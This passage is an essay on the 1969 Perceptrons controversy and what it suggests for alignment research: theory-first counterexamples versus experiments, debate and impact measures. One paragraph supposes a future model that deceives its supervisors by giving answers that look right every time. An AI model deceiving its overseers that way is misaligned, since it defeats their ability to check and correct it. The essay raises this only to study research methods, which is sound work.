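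### Did the book stop the research?

Much of neural-network research was in trouble before *Perceptrons*, the book popularly blamed for killing it, came out. Olazaran found that a group at Stanford Research Institute had turned to robotics after its neural-network funding ran out in 1966, and that Bernard Widrow, a leading researcher, had already moved on to applications such as antennas and telephone systems.

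Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons but could not get the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that Rosenblatt could not attract more funding even well before the book appeared. Growth in American science funding had slowed from about 1965, and military agencies increasingly wanted practical results. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had far more money, had chosen symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

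The arguments in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* may still have contributed to the decline before the book was published, because many of them were well known by the mid-1960s. Olazaran describes the book as the last push. Minsky went further, telling an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers had appeared on perceptrons before the book "put a stop to those". Papert acknowledged that some hostility had gone into the work and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. But he also said people had taken the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less".

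Olazaran argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that this interpretation took hold because symbolic AI was becoming established and needed legitimacy. Some of his evidence on funding comes from interviews about 20 years after the events, so it remains uncertain how much *Perceptrons* contributed. The book seems to have helped convince people that neural network research had failed, when the field was already in decline.

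It is also unclear whether more money would have brought the breakthrough sooner. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Leaving neural networks in 1966 may therefore have been a sensible career decision, even though the idea turned out to be good. In Laudan's terms, researchers had grounds to pursue something else, but not to accept that multi-layer networks were useless.

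The perceptron case is also unusual because the losing side eventually won. Historians have more reason to study a comeback than the many abandoned ideas that never recovered, so this case is poor evidence of how often pessimistic verdicts are wrong.

### Counterexamples before experiments?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether rejecting ideas on paper before anyone has tried them is useful. Christiano, Cotra and Xu deliberately rejected ideas this way, using the builder-breaker method. In their view, finding a counterexample early keeps a team from spending time on a method that would fail when it mattered.

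Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda and their colleagues at Google DeepMind put more trust in testing ideas on current models and fixing the flaws. Krakovna took a similar view of impact measures in 2019.

The trade-off depends on the deadline and on how often theorists reject good ideas. Suppose a team has 20 ideas, only one of which would work, and each takes a year to test. If the team has five years and tests ideas at random, it has a 25% chance of finding the good one. If theorists first review all 20 in a few months, they reject 17 of the 19 bad ideas but have a one-in-three chance of rejecting the good one. The team then has time to test the two or three that remain, so its chance of success rises to about 67%. With 20 years, the team would do better to skip the review and test every idea, because it would be certain to find the good one.

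This calculation favours counterexamples when time is short, but only if the theorists leave something to test. The worst-case standard can be so strict that nothing passes. Backpropagation would have failed it, for example, because training occasionally gets stuck. Christiano and colleagues avoided part of this problem by acknowledging that strategies they had ruled out on paper might still work in practice.

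Experiments may be less reliable in alignment than they were in the perceptron case. The correct answers to XOR are known, so Rumelhart and colleagues could count the two failures. But a model that deceives its supervisors might give answers that look right every time. Experimenters can partly get round this by hiding an answer they know from the supervisors, but a future model might fail differently. A few failures in hundreds of runs also matter little when a network is learning XOR, but may be unacceptable when a single failure could be catastrophic.

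Theory and experiment can also correct each other. Barnes and Christiano recognised how serious obfuscated arguments were only after watching people debate; a theorist working alone might have dismissed the problem as a curiosity. The two then used formal logic to show why it was hard to fix, whereas an experimenter might have kept changing the debate rules.

### Questions to ask of a verdict

The trouble in 1969 came from treating a proof and a guess as one verdict. Three questions are enough to separate them:

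| Question | The proof about parity | The guess about more layers |
|---|---|---|
| What did the researchers show? | At least one detector must see the whole image. | They offered a judgement and said so. |
| What did they assume? | Only the weights leading from the detectors to the output can change. | Apparently, that networks with more layers would lack the virtues of simple ones, such as guaranteed learning. |
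| What would reverse it? | A mistake in the proof. | A practical way to train hidden units. |

The answers also suggest what to do next. Someone who accepted the proof in 1969 had good reason to stop enlarging single-layer machines for tasks like parity, and equally good reason to look for a way to train hidden units. Minsky and Papert had described that problem clearly, though they did not expect anyone to solve it.

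A verdict is harder to use when it leaves one of these questions unanswered. The lower bound for debate rests on the explicit assumption that nobody can learn about human judgement except by asking for it, so researchers know what a better protocol would have to get around. Turner explains frankly why he gave up on impact measures, but he doesn't name a result that would have changed his mind back.
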